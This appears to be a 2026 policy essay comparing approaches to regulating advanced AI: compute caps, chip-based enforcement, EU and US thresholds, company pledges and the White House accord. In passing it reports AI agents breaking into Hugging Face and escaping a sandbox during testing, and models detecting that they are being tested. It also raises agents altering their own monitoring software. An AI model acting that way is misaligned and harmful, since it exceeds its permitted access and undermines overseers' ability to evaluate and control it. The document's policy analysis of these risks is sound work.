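A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The fourth row amounts to a ban for now, since nobody can give such a guarantee for a large language model.

The caps are 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The H100 was Nvidia's standard AI chip when Aguirre was working on the essay. A hundred thousand H100s can together do roughly 10²⁰ operations per second, and at full speed they would reach the training cap in about four months.

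Because regulation takes years to write, Aguirre also wants legislators to make developers liable for any harm done by a system with all three properties, even if the developers were careful. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A company could escape this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. This might well persuade companies to build safer products. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest harms.

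He would enforce the caps through hardware. Software crosses borders in seconds, but one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Modern phones already reject unapproved software and can lock themselves if their owners report them stolen. AI chips could similarly stop working unless the seller or a regulator kept renewing their permission to run. They could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The regulator could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within two thousandths would show that the chip was no more than 300 kilometres away.

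The United States would first pause training runs above the cap. It would then require developers to register smaller runs, and it would negotiate a treaty with China and other countries that make advanced chips. A new agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check that everyone complied.

### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, published a much shorter proposal, the Superintelligence Statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's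 national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The practical difference depends on how soon anyone could meet the conditions. If scientists needed 30 years to agree that superintelligence was safe, Russell's requirement would act as a ban for that long.

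The statement covers less than Aguirre's plan, because it would still allow a company to build human-level AI. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how an inspector would recognise a superintelligence project before it succeeded. The American government has since made the word "superintelligence" less useful for legislation. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

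### Products at the line

When Aguirre drew his line in March 2025, almost nothing on sale had reached it. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 could spend eight days building an operating system, which suggests it was strong in all three properties. Models reached this point gradually, over several releases. Earlier models already had the breadth, later ones added expertise, and each version after that could handle slightly longer tasks. A regulator who waited for a model to obviously cross the line would have found millions of customers already using the product.

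Aguirre anticipated some of this, writing that people would never all agree on whether AGI existed and that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others. The compute cap was his backstop, since officials can count operations without settling what intelligence is. He set it above any system that existed then. But by Genewein and colleagues' figures, the raw computing power that developers buy grows almost fourfold a year, so the largest models have probably passed his limit of 10²⁷ operations by now. Imposing the cap today might therefore mean withdrawing products, which is much harder politically than banning something nobody has yet.

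The other common objection is that another country will cross the line. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argues that a testing agency would create queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). Aguirre's plan partly addresses this by letting the United States lift its pause if other countries refused to follow. He also thinks the United States and China would each have to conclude independently that superintelligence was against its own interests. He points out that no army has bred genetically engineered soldiers, though doing so is probably feasible, and admits that outsiders have a poor record of stopping great powers from building what they badly want.

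China's refusal is also an assumption so far. When American executives proposed slowing down in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. That is weak evidence that China is willing to cooperate, since state media would say it whether or not China was willing. Any willingness also may not last. Levin and Maas warned that easy cooperation while AGI looks distant could give people who work on international rules a false sense of security.

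### Resilience instead of a ban

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. They reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, whether by licences, export controls or a ban on freely downloadable models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and that falling costs keep putting it within reach of more people. They also argue that restrictions would leave a few companies with most of the power, and everyone else unprepared if a dangerous model leaked.

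They prefer resilience, which is the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working, and they group the measures that would build it into four kinds:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more
- setting up direct defences, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers
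- spreading AI more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

They think the first three would help whatever happens. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

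Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explains how resilience would work against deliberate misuse. A terrorist who gets biological advice from an AI still has to buy materials and equipment, so a government can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening also catches terrorists who never used AI. In computer security, automatic tools have been finding flaws for years on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them for free, but they became standard equipment for defenders, who know their own systems best.

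Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The case is a good warning about overreach, but encryption is mainly a defensive tool, so it is a poor guide to technologies that help attackers more than defenders.

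Resilience, however, may come too late. *AI as Normal Technology* relies on organisations taking years to adopt new tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't need that time. They also call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming", and blame slow procedures and too many people with a veto. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 3,000-fold in that time.

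*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Like those who consider AI a normal technology, it calls for stronger defences. However, resilience cannot help with an irreversible failure, such as the permanent loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to weed out badly behaved systems in low-stakes settings before trusting them with anything important, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested.

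The best argument against restricting the leading models is still that openly released models trail them by a few months, so a restriction gains only a few months unless governments restrict open models too. That delay achieves nothing unless people use it to repair software and train hospital staff. Opponents of restriction accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A short restriction and a large investment in defence are therefore more compatible than the two camps' arguments suggest.

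### Thresholds in law

Even if AI develops gradually, a law can create a decision point by setting a numerical threshold. People mature gradually too, but a fixed voting age spares a country from having to define maturity before each election. Several laws use compute thresholds in the same way.

The European AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). A lower threshold of 10²³ helps identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

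Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Amendments that summer postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027 or later, but left the duties for general-purpose models in force (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

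The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within weeks. In late August it sent formal questions about security, outside testing and monitoring to developers, including some of the most advanced, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also asked more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to supply them and explain how they comply with European copyright rules. If the answers fall short, the office can test a model itself. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, regards the questions as the start of active enforcement. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

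The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but a company could build human-level AI, or even a superintelligence, without engaging in any of them.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump rescinded it. California used the same threshold in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. That law required developers above the threshold to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue over $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Neither state required developers to get permission to train a model. Also in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to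 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### How a threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, though the figure is very uncertain. At that rate, if a system needs *C* operations today, an equally able one will need *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years.

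| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's 10²⁶? | Above Europe's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | At the line | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

With a threefold improvement each year, the ability falls below the European threshold after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. At 2.5-fold a year, an older estimate for image recognition that Aguirre cites, it would take 2.5 years. If AI sped up research enough to make the improvement tenfold a year, it would take one year.

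A regulator could keep up with a threefold annual improvement by cutting the threshold by two-thirds each year. After five years, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have fallen to 4 × 10²², below the level at which the European rules start to treat a model as general-purpose. By then the rule would cover many small companies and university laboratories.

Meanwhile, rising budgets are pushing ordinary models over the European threshold. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released free of charge in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The Commission, with 36 evaluators, could then assign at most one or two to each model. Experts and European governments had asked for the threshold to be updated,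 but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers unremarkable models and misses dangerous ones that were trained efficiently. It works best for the first system with a new ability, because that system is usually expensive to train. Governments then have perhaps two years to prepare before developers can reproduce the ability below the threshold.

Developers can get around a threshold on training compute in two ways, both of which Aguirre tries to block. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, so he counts the large model's compute as well. They can also let a trained model work on a problem for longer or in many copies, so he wants a cap on operations per second.

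Anthropic proposed a different remedy in June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company suggested that legislators start with compute thresholds, review them at least once a year and eventually replace them with thresholds based on what a model can do. It also proposed a risk report every six months, an independent evaluator, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient one (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

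Capability thresholds measure what people care about, but nobody can apply them until the model exists. They also depend on tests, and current models often detect signs that they are being tested. Compute is a cruder measure, but a company knows it before training begins. It makes sense to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next.

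### Where someone still has to choose

Even if AI reaches human level gradually, companies make some identifiable choices along the way. The largest is to start a training run. Managers reserve the computers months ahead and approve a budget, so an official could ask for a safety plan at that stage. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that a company can delay one.

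Release is the easiest choice for governments to supervise because it has a date and is public. But a rule about release doesn't prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had never gone on sale. A company could also keep its best model private and use it for research.

Handing AI research over to AI is harder to regulate. OpenAI's agents already do several days' work for each day of work its researchers do, and no manager had to approve the whole change at once. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, citing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Constantin counts more than a thousand people at AI companies who called for an effort of this kind.

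Rules could require people to make explicit decisions during this drift. For example, a law could require a named person to approve every training run that an AI agent designs, or every change an agent makes to the software that monitors it. The law would also require companies to record how often these people refused. If people began approving everything automatically, an inspector could at least see this in the records.

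### Promises in 2026

Companies have also tried to bind themselves. From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in a public statement against the company that autumn (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). A promise constrains a company little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive, although withdrawing it in public invites criticism.

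On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, though not to stop, so that there would be enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm it. He offered outside evaluators desks and badges at Anthropic, with freedom to publish what they found. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said the same day that they agreed. Trump replied that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX".

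Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law. The reason became clear on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among rivals that would give customers less for their money (Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman had said that safety work could begin without a waiver.

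Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to produce less, and an agreed slowdown resembles that even if its purpose is safety. But publicly agreeing with an essay is much less binding than signing a contract, and the court may find that the companies agreed on nothing definite. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused alone later that month, for the second time, after its agents escaped a sandbox again. But each company fears falling behind if it pauses alone for long. If the plaintiffs win, the most secure way for competitors to slow down together will be a law that binds them all.

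The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
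2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies have until 31 December to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

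These controls could have helped in July, when OpenAI's staff dismissed an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. An auditor might have asked why nobody had applied the company's monitoring software to the test. But Business Standard notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces a passage in which the signatories acknowledge that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

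### Who should decide

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties, and 8% thought development was too slow. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, published with the Superintelligence Statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current lack of rules.

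The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because someone who rejects the current lack of rules may still want the country to move fast. The institute also campaigns for the prohibition it asked about. AP-NORC has no such stake, so its finding is more convincing. But neither result shows what people would give up for a slower pace, such as a better medical assistant next year.

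People already speed up AI as customers. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and pay for a better model the same evening. This isn't irrational, since cancelling one subscription wouldn't slow AI down. Kurzweil trusted the market to absorb people's values, but customers can only choose among the products on offer. As voters, they can support a limit that applies to everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not, even with majority support, restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they include estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe among such beliefs. This is a serious objection to banning a student's experiment, but a weaker one to licensing a training run that costs billions of dollars, because few people lose any freedom and everyone else bears the risk. Aguirre complains that the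 developers never asked humanity whether it approved. Humanity has no way to answer as a whole, but a legislature can vote on whether a company needs a licence for its next large training run, even if its members disagree about whether the result would be AGI.
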